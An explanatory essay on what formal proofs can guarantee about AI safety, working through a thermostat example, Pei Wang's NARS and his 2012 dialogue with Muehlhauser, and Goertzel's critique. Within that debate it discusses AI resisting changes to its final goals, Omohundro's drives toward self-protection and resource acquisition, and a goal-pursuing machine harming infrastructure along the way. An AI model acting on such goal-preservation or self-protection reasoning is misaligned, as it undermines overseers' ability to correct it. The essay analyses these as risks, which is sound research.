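# Proofs About an AI's Internals and Guarantees About Its Behavior in an Unknown World

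## What does a proof about a program establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program has some stated property. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small research group hoped such proofs could help keep a very capable AI safe. Its critics replied that no proof about an AI's design could settle what a learning system would do in a world it only partly knows. Part of the trouble is that people use "provable" for several quite different claims. The differences are easier to see in a thermostat than in an AI.

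### The Institute and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but then began to worry that future systems could far exceed human intelligence and do great harm. In 2005 the Institute started work in Silicon Valley on finding and managing such risks, and in January 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its central project was Friendly AI, which *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) described as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The Institute was interested in proof because of this need for stability. It expected an advanced AI to modify itself by rewriting its own code or building its own successor, perhaps through a very long series of changes, and one bad change could be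 enough to spoil its goals.

Several of the critics were themselves trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle a wide range of problems rather than one task. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University and chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the fullest version of the objection in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Depending on what "AGI" meant, he agreed with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, that AGI is likely this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence, and that a good result will take careful effort. But Wang held that nobody can guarantee the safety of a learning system, because claims about its behavior are empirical conclusions, not theorems. He also reported that most AGI researchers did not accept the Friendly AI approach and had not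 bothered to criticize it, though this was his impression, not a survey result. Muehlhauser put the same list of shared beliefs to other AGI researchers. He and Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI company Novamente and had founded the AGI conference series, agreed on much and disputed much in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) began with the same list, this time put to Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

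### A thermostat in the sun

A thermostat's program repeatedly reads a temperature sensor and switches the heater on if the reading is below 18 degrees and off otherwise. An engineer wants to prove that the heater is on whenever the sensor reads below 18. Written in logic, this is the *specification*, the formal statement of the property to be proved. The proof is very short. If the reading is below 18, the first branch of the program runs and the heater comes on. If it is 18 or more, the specification holds whether the heater is on or off. This proof covers every possible reading, while a tester could only try some of them. Proofs about real software run to many thousands of steps, and another program usually checks them, but they use the same kind of argument.

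In formal verification, calling code "correct" means only that it conforms to a specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function named "increment" that subtracts one. If the specification requires only that the function take a whole number and return a whole number, the function is provably correct.

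If sunlight warms the sensor to 24 degrees while the air in the room is at 12, the heater stays off and the room stays cold. The theorem is still true, because it is about the sensor's readings, and the reading is 24. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) make the general point in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs. They define a proof as a sound, machine-checked deductive argument about a formal model of a system, and they note that no observation of the physical world can refute a sound argument about a model. An observation can, however, refute the separate, empirical claim that the real system behaves like the model.

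The household wanted a warm room, not a particular sensor reading. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* sets out software engineers' standard vocabulary for this distinction. A requirement is a desired relationship among things in the environment, such as the warmth of the room. A specification describes machine behavior that is enough to bring the requirement about, and it may mention only those parts of the environment that the machine shares, such as the sensor reading and the state of the heater's switch. Whether a given behavior is enough depends on how the environment connects the reading to the room's temperature.

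That connection is an *environment assumption*, a premise about the world outside the program on which a theorem depends. If the engineer assumes that the sensor always reads within half a degree of the true air temperature, she can prove a stronger theorem, that the heater is on whenever the air is below 17.5 degrees. At that temperature the reading is below 18, so the program turns the heater on. If she also assumes that the heater warms the room by at least 0.1 degrees a minute whenever it is on, she can prove something useful to the household. A room that has dropped to 16 degrees will be back at 17.5 within fifteen minutes, plus the short time the program needs to take a reading.

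Both theorems are valid, but neither guarantees anything in the sunlit room, where the first assumption is false. No change to the code will make it true. The manufacturer can print an instruction to mount the sensor on a shaded wall, but somebody has to follow it. Murray and van Oorschot separate assumptions like this, which whoever deploys the system can enforce, from those they call domain hypotheses, which are outside anyone's control and taken on trust. One domain hypothesis is that the sensor's electronics perform as the data sheet specifies.

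### Four claims of rising strength

With this in hand it is possible to separate four things that someone might mean by calling an AI provably safe.

1. The code satisfies an invariant, a property that holds at every step of every run.
2. The system chooses whatever its own beliefs say best serves its goal.
3. The system's behavior is safe in every environment of a stated class.
4. The system's behavior will be safe in the actual world.

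The claims are listed from least to most ambitious, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, an engineer can prove claim 3 about a thermostat, even though claim 2 hardly applies to it because a thermostat has no real beliefs.

The heater rule is an invariant. Claim 2 needs a system with something that plays the part of beliefs and goals, and engineers have proved results close to it for systems of that kind. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, worked on satellites, rescue robots and cruise control in which a separate program, the "agent", makes the high-level decisions from explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. The obvious safety property for such a machine is

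$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$$

where the box means "at all future moments": nothing bad ever happens. They replaced it with

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

which puts the agent's beliefs between the box and the world. At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is the case. One of their properties for a rescue robot runs along these lines: if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes that the human is free or intends to free them. A robot that takes a rolled-up carpet for a survivor, and sets about digging out the carpet, satisfies this. So does a robot that wrongly believes it has already freed someone.

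The substitution makes the problem tractable. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which software checks a property on every possible execution of a program. To check the original property, they would have needed a model of collapsed buildings and everything in them. For the version about beliefs, they needed only a list of the perceptions that could reach the agent, and the model checker tried every combination. The result holds whether the incoming information is true or false. They state that the guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects on the world, which they leave to a separate analysis of the control system.

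Claim 3 brings the environment back in, as a mathematical object. Write $E$ for the class of environments and $P$ for the program, and the theorem has the form

$$\text{for every } e \text{ in } E,\quad \text{Safe}(P, e).$$

The fifteen-minute theorem about the thermostat is of this type. Its class contains every room in which the sensor is accurate to half a degree and the heater gains at least 0.1 degrees a minute, and "safe" means the room is back to 17.5 degrees in time. Such theorems can be proved, though it often takes great effort. One common method models the program and its surroundings together as a hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states, each with equations for the quantities that vary smoothly. Dennis and colleagues point out that an algorithm is sure to solve the model-checking problem only for limited classes of these automata. They also worried that the assumptions behind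 a guarantee of this kind tend to sit deep inside the model, where users, and sometimes even the people who built it, may not see them. This second worry matters more for the argument about AI.

Claim 4 replaces the class $E$ with a single environment, the real one, which we can call $e^*$. Claim 4 follows from claim 3 if we add the premise that $e^*$ belongs to $E$. No theorem can establish that premise, because it is about sunlight and walls or, for an AI, about people, markets, other machines and whatever else the system meets. Making $E$ large enough to be sure of including the real world usually makes the theorem false. If $E$ contained every conceivable environment, for example, it would contain one where somebody has cut the heater's cable and no program could keep the room warm.

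Mathematics alone can prove the first three claims, as statements about formal models, but not the fourth. Even the invariant depends on physical assumptions once the program runs on a chip. A proof about a program normally assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to that cell, and Murray and van Oorschot cite "row-hammer" attacks, which break this assumption. Wang's objection was to claim 4, but the Institute had already written in 2010 that it hoped for guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, given its knowledge, which is much closer to claim 2.

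### From the stated class to the actual world

The step from claim 3 to claim 4 is therefore a matter of probability, and we can describe it fairly exactly. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe throughout a class of environments, then switches it on. How could harm still occur?

The world might lie outside the class, as it did for the thermostat in the sun. Or the specification might miss the harm. The heater rule requires heat when the reading is low and puts no limit on heat at other times, so a thermostat that never switches the heater off satisfies it in full, and cooks the household in July. Or the proof might contain an error, or the hardware might fail to do what the program tells it to, say because a relay has stuck. If none of these things happens, the theorem applies, the machine behaves as the theorem describes, and "safe" in the theorem covers the harm in question, so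 the harm does not occur. Harm therefore requires at least one of them, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{world outside the class}) + P(\text{specification misses the harm}) + P(\text{proof or hardware fails}).$$

Computer Things gives nearly the same division, based on programming practice: proved code goes wrong because the assumptions were wrong, the properties were wrong, or the proof was invalid. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* also includes the inequality's second and third terms, as an incomplete specification and a faulty proof.

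The inequality does not require the events to be independent or clearly distinct, which is useful because some failures fit more than one category. For example, programmers had informal proofs that binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, was correct. The proofs treated whole numbers as unlimited in size, but on a real machine a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things counts this as proving the wrong property, but allows that one could argue it was a false assumption about the environment. Counting the same failure under both terms only makes the bound higher than it needs to be. The first term has to cover the whole period for which the system runs, because an assumption that held on the day of the proof can fail later, when someone moves the sensor or a supplier changes a part.

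If the probability is 0.02 that the world lies outside the class, 0.01 that the specification misses the harm, and 0.001 that the proof or the hardware fails, then the probability of harm is at most their sum, 0.031, or about one in thirty-two. A perfect proof and flawless hardware would lower this bound to 0.030, an improvement of only about 3 percent, because they remove the smallest term. Halving the chance that the world lies outside the class would lower the bound to 0.021, which is ten times the reduction.

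These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any system, and Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can put trustworthy probabilities on a proof's assumptions without a great deal of data to check them against. A thermostat maker could collect such data by inspecting a few thousand living rooms, but the builder of the first AI of its kind has no comparable record. The ordering of the terms has slightly better support than their sizes. According to Computer Things, bugs in proof-checking software are far rarer than every other way in which verified code goes wrong. This is a practitioner's judgment rather than a count, but it is believable. It does not extend to proofs that people check by eye, where invalid steps are fairly common.

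The bound is also a ceiling and not an estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the fuller formula, which they developed for calculations of very unlikely catastrophes. Let $H$ be the catastrophe, $S$ the event that the argument for safety is sound, and $F$ the event that it is flawed. Then

$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(F)\,P(H \mid F).$$

An expert's report supplies only $P(H \mid S)$, the risk if its argument is sound. In their example, that risk is one in a billion, but the reader gives one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe occurs if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A safety theorem is the extreme case, where the risk is exactly zero if the argument is sound, so $P(S)\,P(H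 \mid S)$ vanishes and only $P(F)\,P(H \mid F)$ remains. The three-term sum is an upper limit on $P(F)$, provided "sound" covers the assumptions and the hardware as well as the logic. Many failures would be harmless, such as sunlight falling on a sensor in a room that is warm anyway. If only one failure in ten would hurt anybody, the upper limit on the risk falls from 0.031 to 0.0031.

The proof is still worth having, because it is the reason the third term is only 0.001. Without it, that term would be the chance that an unverified program misbehaves somewhere in the class, which for a large program could easily exceed the other two terms combined.

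## Why did Pei Wang think a learning system cannot be guaranteed safe?

In April 2012, Muehlhauser asked Wang what he meant by "AGI", and Wang replied that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Many definitions of intelligence list things that an intelligent system can do, but Wang's also specifies what the system lacks, and he thought that this lack made guaranteed safety impossible. Part of his case does depend on it, but the rest would apply equally to a thermostat because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

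### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang calls this shortage the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) breaks it into three requirements. The system must be finite, with constant processor speed and storage capacity. It must work in real time, which means that a problem can turn up at any moment and an answer may lose value while the system looks for it. It must also be open, accepting problems and information with any content, as long as they are in a format it can read.

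Every computer has limited resources, so Wang distinguished machines by whether their resources are sufficient for their tasks. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives some everyday examples. When someone saves a file to a full disk, the computer leaves the user to decide what to delete. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, a user who can wait only two seconds usually gets nothing, and a user who waits longer than three doesn't get a better result. Such a machine attempts only goals that its limited resources are sufficient for. Wang wanted to reserve the word "intelligence" for machines that attempt goals for which their resources are insufficient.

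A machine of that kind cannot be guaranteed to find the right answer or the best plan, so Wang needed another standard for judging it. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he treated intelligence as a form of rationality in which a system does the best it can with knowledge and resources that are insufficient for the problem. He also held that minor repairs to the traditional theories, which assume that some kind of knowledge or resource is sufficient, would not produce a theory of this form of rationality. His view had hardly changed by 2019, when *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

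Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had objected to putting resource limits into the definition of intelligence. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, they argued, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Hutter's model of an ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power, and its supporters hoped to judge practical systems by how closely they approximate it. Wang replied that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, whatever anyone calls them, and that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. If he is right, a theorem about an ideal reasoner may be a poor guide to the safety of any real machine.

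### How NARS weighs evidence

Wang built these ideas into a program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). His own list, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, covers work on NARS from a 1993 technical report on version 2.2 to a 2025 second edition of the book on its logic. A "belief" in NARS is a stored sentence, such as "crows are black", together with two numbers. Nothing below depends on whether a machine can believe things as people do.

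The two numbers come from amounts of evidence. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, writes $w^+$ for the amount of evidence in favor of a statement and $w$ for the total amount for and against. The *frequency* $f$ and the *confidence* $c$ are then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that Wang normally sets to 1. A system that has seen a single crow, which was black, and a system that has seen ten thousand crows, all black, both have a frequency of 1. Their confidence differs, at 0.5 for the first system and 0.9999 for the second. Confidence measures how much the frequency could still move when a little more evidence comes in. For anything learned from experience it stays below 1, however much evidence accumulates. Wang reserves a confidence of exactly 1 for knowledge that observation cannot revise, such as mathematics.

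To compare options, the system needs one number, which Wang calls the expectation:

$$e = c\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{w^+ + k/2}{w + k}$$

$e$ is one half when there is no evidence and approaches the frequency as evidence accumulates. Wang interprets $e$ as the rate at which the system would bet on the statement if it had to bet for or against it.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has the goal of getting parcels to the front desk, by either the ramp or the lift. The ramp has worked nine times out of ten and the lift three times out of five, so the robot takes the ramp. Then the hospital lays a new, slippery floor on the ramp, and the next ten attempts fail. NARS's *revision* rule combines separate bodies of evidence about the same statement by adding up the amounts, so the ramp's record becomes nine successes in twenty.

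| Belief | Successes | $f$ | $c$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp works, old floor | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| The lift works | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| The ramp works, after ten failures | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.952 | 0.452 |

Now the robot prefers the lift, although nobody has changed its rules of inference, the value of $k$ or its goal of delivering parcels. The preference also reverses if $k$ is 10 instead of 1, with the ramp's expectation falling from 0.70 to 0.47 while the lift's stays at 0.53. The robot's choice depended on the floor, so an engineer who had read every line of the code on the first day could not have worked out which route it would be taking a month later.

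The reversal is also slow. The lift has an expectation of 0.583, so the robot has to fail on the ramp six times before it switches. After five failures the ramp's expectation is still 9.5/16, or 0.594, and the sixth lowers it to 0.559. The robot's confidence rises from 0.909 to 0.952 as the ramp's frequency falls to 0.45, although that frequency describes neither the old floor nor the new one. This happens because revision keeps the old evidence. Wang contrasts revision with updating, in which a system discards old evidence, and he notes that a NARS system can also lose confidence by forgetting evidence or explaining it away. So a full NARS system might adapt faster than the revision rule alone, but only after encountering the new floor.

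### Where its goals come from

A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, describe how the system gets new goals from old ones by reasoning backwards. If Q is a goal, and the system believes that P leads to Q, it considers P as a goal too. Beliefs about actions usually have the form

$$(\text{condition},\ \text{operation}) \Rightarrow \text{consequence}.$$

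The robot might believe that if the ramp is clear and it drives up the ramp, the parcel will reach the desk. It derives the goal of a clear ramp from the goal of a delivered parcel. Once the ramp is clear, it derives the goal of driving up, which it can carry out directly.

NARS does not pursue every goal that it derives. It first calculates a *desire-value*, a pair of numbers like frequency and confidence, which measures how good or bad the result would be for the system's goals. Suppose the robot has four units of evidence that clearing the ramp would be good and none that it would be bad, giving a frequency of 1. It then considers a second goal, leaving visitors undisturbed. Somebody has parked a wheelchair on the ramp, so this goal adds six units of evidence against clearing it. Revision pools the evidence, and the frequency drops to 4 out of 10, or 0.4. If that is too low, the robot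 leaves the wheelchair alone.

All this assumes that the robot considers the second goal in time. NARS would have to consider every relevant belief to process a goal fully, and it usually can't. It also has no fixed procedure for making a decision. The number and order of its inference steps depend on what else is going on at that moment, and Wang and Hammer accept that the same problem may get different results at different times. If the parcel is urgent, the robot may move the wheelchair before it has considered the visitor.

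Derived goals can also persist after they stop serving their original purpose. NARS keeps no permanent link between a derived goal and the goal it came from, and Wang explains why in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Tracking every link would take a great deal of time and memory, and the derived goal may have come to serve another goal or may be useful again later. The robot could therefore go on clearing the ramp for weeks after it has switched to the lift. Wang calls this *goal alienation*, extending the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea of "functional autonomy". He doesn't regard it as a defect, and points out that people play games and enjoy art for their own sake, whatever purposes those activities once served.

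In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang concluded that, except in highly simplified situations, nothing guarantees that the goals a system derives will be logically consistent with the goals people gave it. He was responding to Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a long series of self-modifications. In Wang's view, we cannot assume that a system accurately knows the consequences of its actions unless it is an axiomatic system with unlimited resources.

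Wang also drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism. Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any AGI would derive certain "basic drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Wang thought this very likely but incomplete, because a system with many goals need not put any one of them above all the others. Most people want money, for example, but few would sacrifice everything else to get it. He proposed keeping such goals from becoming dominant, since he saw no point in trying to stop them from forming. This is a reason for hope about some designs, but it depends on the other goals carrying enough weight at the right moment.

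### Three arguments from April 2012

Muehlhauser and Helm's *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* discussed a proposal to program an AI's goal system "to want what we want" before the AI became too capable for people to control. In a later dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang explained why he did not think this would guarantee a safe machine. He gave several arguments in a few paragraphs, and three of them need separate names because they support different conclusions.

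The *drift argument* is that a system derives new goals using beliefs it learned from experience, so those goals are not logical consequences of its initial goals. To control the goals fully, someone would also have to control all of the system's experience, which Wang called practically impossible.

According to the *ignorance argument*, a system can still do damage in a new situation because it doesn't know enough, even if people agree on the right goals and find a way to enforce them. The hospital robot might spill a chemical while doing what everyone wanted it to do, because nobody had told it about the chemical.

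The *evidence argument* is that "this AI is safe" is an empirical conclusion, not a theorem. Wang added that designing the system with logic or probability theory would not change this, although the evidence for its safety might be strong. He also applied AIKR to the designers, saying that they should do their best to make AI safer but that their best judgment could still be wrong.

Wang also asked where the specification of the right goals would come from, given how rarely people agree about anything. This is a serious problem for Friendly AI, but it concerns the choice of goals, so even a perfect proof technique would not solve it.

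In 2010 the Institute said it hoped for a guarantee about what an agent is trying to do, given what it knows. The ignorance argument is compatible with such a guarantee and implies only that it would not be enough to keep people safe. The evidence argument is also compatible with it, provided that nobody mistakes the guarantee for one about the actual world. The drift argument threatens the hope itself. If a system cannot regularly check its actions against its final goals, it will sometimes fail to do what it believes would best serve them, so nobody can prove that it always does.

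### Does every learning system drift?

A derived goal can fail the goal it came from in two ways. In the first, the system believes that P leads to Q, and the belief is false. The robot drives up the slippery ramp to deliver the parcel, and the parcel doesn't arrive. Any system that plans with fallible beliefs can fail like this, so this is the ignorance argument again with an intermediate step.

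In the other, the system keeps pursuing P even though its own beliefs no longer connect P with any of its other goals. The robot that keeps clearing a ramp it never uses has this fault. Whether a system has it depends heavily on the design. A typical chess program doesn't, because it evaluates its possible moves afresh every turn against the fixed aim of winning, and so abandons an attack that is no longer promising.

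Wang's answer to examples like chess was that a chess program can start afresh because the legal moves are few and the rules never change. A general-purpose system has too many possible actions to list, and Wang and Hammer argue that it cannot always check its actions against a "super goal". The goals that matter in practice are the ones active at the moment.

This seems right, but "cannot always" still allows for checking sometimes. A designer could let the system store derived goals, make it re-derive them from time to time, more often where a mistake would do more harm, and have it delete any that had lost their justification. NARS already does something like this to some extent. By Wang's account, it rewards promising and coherent goals and penalizes deviating ones. Such checks would make drift rarer without ruling it out. AIKR therefore supports only the conclusion that a general system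 with limited resources may sometimes act on a goal that is no longer justified. How often this happens and how much harm it does depend on design choices, which other designers could make differently from those of NARS.

When the 2012 paper appeared, a reader of its online announcement asked whether Wang meant that any practical way of deriving goals must produce logical inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies were desirable. Wang's writings suggest that he believed something like both. Only the first claim counts against a guarantee of safety. If alienated goals are useful but avoidable, someone who cared enough about safety could do without them and accept a less flexible machine.

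Muehlhauser replied to the drift argument on 19 April. He agreed that derived goals would change with experience, but wrote that an advanced AI would have reason to preserve its final goals. He quoted Bostrom's reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent will probably get more of what it wants now if its future self still wants it and works for it. So if the robot foresees that a change to its code would leave it indifferent to parcels, its present desire to deliver them gives it a reason to prevent the change.

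This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that experience will overwrite an AI's final goals. Wang may have invited that reading by saying in the dialogue that the goals a system actively pursues constantly change. But his account of NARS only requires that the initial goals lose their dominance, not that they be overwritten. The robot could keep its parcel-delivery goal unchanged in memory and still spend the whole afternoon clearing the ramp.

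One could extend Bostrom's reasoning to answer this. An agent that cares about its final goals also has a reason to review its derived goals and drop the ones that no longer help. But it may be unable to do so reliably, because protecting its goals requires foreseeing which changes would affect them, and reviewing them requires time and an accurate idea of what serves what. Under AIKR, the agent can't count on having any of these. The extended argument suggests that drift is less likely in a very capable system, perhaps much less likely, but this is a prediction about how such systems will behave, and no one has proved it for every system that learns. Less drift is also not entirely reassuring, because an AI that protects its final goals will protect bad ones just as carefully.

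### More knowledge and Super Mario

Muehlhauser also conceded that fixed final goals would not make an AI's behavior exactly predictable, because the behavior would also depend on its knowledge and resources. But he thought that plenty of both would make the outcome easier to predict. People who know a very capable system's final goals can expect with some confidence that its actions will aim at those goals, and the more knowledge it has, the more confident they can be that it will succeed. He wrote that if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros.* within thirty minutes, we could be pretty confident that it would do so.

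The example works because one can predict the outcome without predicting the steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but can be fairly sure who will win. This is a real reply to the ignorance argument, at least where ignorance would make the system fail at its own goal. For instance, a machine that understands ramps, floors and lifts will deliver more parcels than one that doesn't.

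It does less for safety than it seems to, though, because *Super Mario Bros.* is a small world with fixed rules, and the ignorance argument was about novel situations. There, long experience can even be a handicap. Suppose the robot had succeeded on the old floor 90 times out of 100, the same success rate as before but with ten times the evidence. After the change of floor, it would have to fail 55 times before the lift looked better, compared with six times for the robot with only ten trials. A learner that detects changes in its surroundings, or gives old evidence less weight, would switch much sooner. Muehlhauser presumably had in mind a system that knows the floor has changed, and such a system would not have this difficulty. But then the reply assumes that the system has the relevant knowledge, whereas Wang assumes that it does not.

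More resources may not close the gap either, because AIKR is about a system's means relative to its tasks, and a more capable machine usually takes on harder tasks. A robot that can plan one hospital's deliveries may soon be planning a city's, and it might be just as short of what it needs even if it knows a hundred times more than before.

A machine can also reach a known goal and still do any amount of harm along the way. Muehlhauser himself wrote that nobody yet knew how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what people want, so its success would have many unintended consequences. The machine in his example may finish the game in time, but do something terrible to the electricity supply to make sure that it finishes. The example therefore gives reason to be confident that the machine will reach its goal, and to worry about what else it will do. Read this way, it is closer to Wang's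 conclusion than it first appears, although Wang feared a machine that knows too little, while Muehlhauser feared one that knows a great deal and has the wrong goal.

Neither reply addresses the evidence argument, and Muehlhauser did not really try to rebut it. He wrote of "some confidence" and of being "pretty confident", as people do about empirical conclusions. He even agreed that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time, which people at the Institute had conceded before.

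The evidence argument applies to every machine, even the thermostat, so it does not depend on NARS or on learning. Wang's confidence measure reflects the division between theorems and empirical claims, since only matters such as mathematics can have a confidence of 1. To show that learning systems are harder to guarantee safe than other machines, Wang needs to add that a learner's behavior depends on a history of experience that nobody can write down in advance.

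In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that mathematics cannot guarantee an AGI's safety because its design and initial state do not fully determine its behavior. Even with the complete source code, they write, nobody can predict what a fallible, adaptive system will do over the middle to long term in a complex and unknown environment.

The point about prediction is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about guarantees does not follow from it. A thermostat's behavior also depends on its sensor readings as well as its design, yet the theorem in the previous section covers every possible reading. A similar theorem can hold for a learner. Suppose the last piece of code before a robot's motors reduces any speed command above one meter per second to that limit, and the learning part of the program cannot alter this code. Then an engineer can prove that the motors never receive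 a faster command, whatever the robot has experienced and whatever goals it has acquired, without predicting any of its journeys. Because the theorem is about commands, proving a limit on the robot's actual speed would also require assumptions about the motors. The theorem also leaves many dangers in place, such as a slow robot blocking a fire exit. But it is a mathematical guarantee about an adaptive system. Bieger and colleagues establish a weaker but still important claim, that no such theorem amounts to a proof of safety in an unknown world.

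### Safety at the price of intelligence

On 12 April Wang put his position as a dilemma. The consequences of a system's behavior depend not only on its goals but also on its knowledge, its resources and other factors. If the designers fix all of these factors, they may get guaranteed safety, but the system will be like an ordinary computer and will not be intelligent. His online book gives a version of the dilemma that involves proof, in which designers could allow a system to derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the goals they gave it. Wang thought the result would be a system without any intelligence, which did only what its users literally asked.

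Wang's own argument about evidence implies that keeping everything inside the machine fixed would not guarantee safety. An ordinary computer with fixed software can still be installed in the wrong place, like the thermostat in the sun. Wang perhaps allows for this with the word "may" in his statement. At best, the designers would give up learning to get a machine that is easier to analyze.

The dilemma also leaves out the option of fixing only some of the factors. The speed limiter fixes one rule and still lets the robot learn about ramps and lifts. It is hard to say whether rules of that kind could ever be enough to make a robot safe, but limiting its speed to a walking pace does not stop it from being intelligent.

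The second half of the dilemma is also partly true by definition, because Wang does not count a system with sufficient knowledge and resources as intelligent, however well it performs. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) question this definition with an imaginary type of system they call the Resilient Expert. They start from a bee, which rarely if ever lacks the resources to find its way about. Wang had allowed for such cases by saying that AIKR applies to a system's overall situation and not to every single task. Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can reasonably imagine a system with ample knowledge and resources in every domain that would still count as intelligent, which would make sufficiency and intelligence compatible in principle. Their example does not show that anyone could build such a system for a world as large as ours, and Wang could fairly insist that every real machine will meet problems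 it isn't equipped for.

Muehlhauser dealt with the definition more briefly. He and Anna Salamon had stipulated that by "intelligence" they meant the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and they were interested in machines that match or exceed humans at this in virtually every domain. He replied that such a machine could be dangerous whether or not it satisfied AIKR, and that Wang could call the capacity something else. Muehlhauser was surely right about this, since people who are worried about a machine won't worry less because it doesn't meet a particular definition of intelligence.

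A trade-off remains, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition. The more kinds of problem a system has to handle without its designers' help, the more often it will do things they never evaluated. They can make it easier to prove things about the system by narrowing its tasks or restricting its actions, but it will then be useful for less. Wang described the two ends of this scale, and most of the interesting engineering is somewhere between them.

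Wang therefore concluded that nobody could work out how to make AGI safe before working out how to build it. He expected safety to come mainly from educating early systems, and thought that a theory of education would have to come from working with them. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of the open problems on his list, such as finding out what humans actually want, did not require knowing how to build an AGI. He had recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. He also asked whether Wang's faith in more research on all related topics extended to making a bird flu virus more deadly. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence or argument to ask other researchers to slow down. On 20 April he closed the discussion, saying that each side had made its beliefs clear.

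One commenter on the dialogue noticed a tension between Wang's pessimism about guarantees and his confidence about going ahead. If building an AGI is like raising a child, but with far more uncertainty about the result, the commenter said, it sounds very risky. Another replied that children mostly grow up to be average people and rarely turn into Genghis Khan, and a third asked how safe everyone else would be if an average person acquired superhuman power. Wang's three arguments are reasons not to wait for a proof of safety in the actual world, because that proof will never come, but they don't show how dangerous it would be to proceed without one.

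## What must be assumed about the world before a safety theorem applies?

Ben Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, but his reasons do not depend on a theory of intelligence. The Institute had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and had for a while given him the title of Director of Research. He was still one of its advisers in October 2010, when he criticized what he called its "Scary Idea" in an essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. The idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something very like it, will probably wipe out the human race. Goertzel saw no good argument that extinction was so likely. His doubts about proof would deserve an answer even if the Institute was right about the danger.

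### What "provably" leaves out

Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what they meant by "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he suggested that a "provably non-dangerous" AGI might be one whose safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. He did not specify whether that party was the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself. On this reading, a proof of safety combines a theorem about a class of environments with someone's judgment that the real world belongs to that class.

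Goertzel's main example of such an assumption was physics. A proof about a program concerns a mathematical computer, and a physical computer behaves like a mathematical one only if certain laws of nature hold. Human understanding of those laws seems to change radically from time to time, so he thought the next revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant.

How worrying this is depends on how much error the theorem tolerates. When relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, it barely changed the predictions for ordinary machines. For a car traveling at 30 meters per second, the two theories' predictions about the passage of time differ by roughly five parts in a thousand trillion. The thermostat's theorem allows the sensor an error of half a degree, so a revision that small would not invalidate it. A theorem with no such margin no longer applies if any of the laws it assumes is even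 slightly wrong. The greater danger is that an advanced AGI might operate outside the conditions in which people have tested the current laws, for example by building devices unlike any that exist.

An assumption about the world can be true while a machine is weak and become false because the machine is capable. For example, a trading program may assume that its own orders don't move prices, which is true only while its orders are small. Goertzel's strangest example was an alien race that is waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333, at which point it will eat us or merge with us. He wrote that no formal proof can rule this out and that nobody can meaningfully estimate the odds. A bridge inspector can ignore aliens because the bridge doesn't make an attack more likely, but these aliens would act because the AGI had succeeded.

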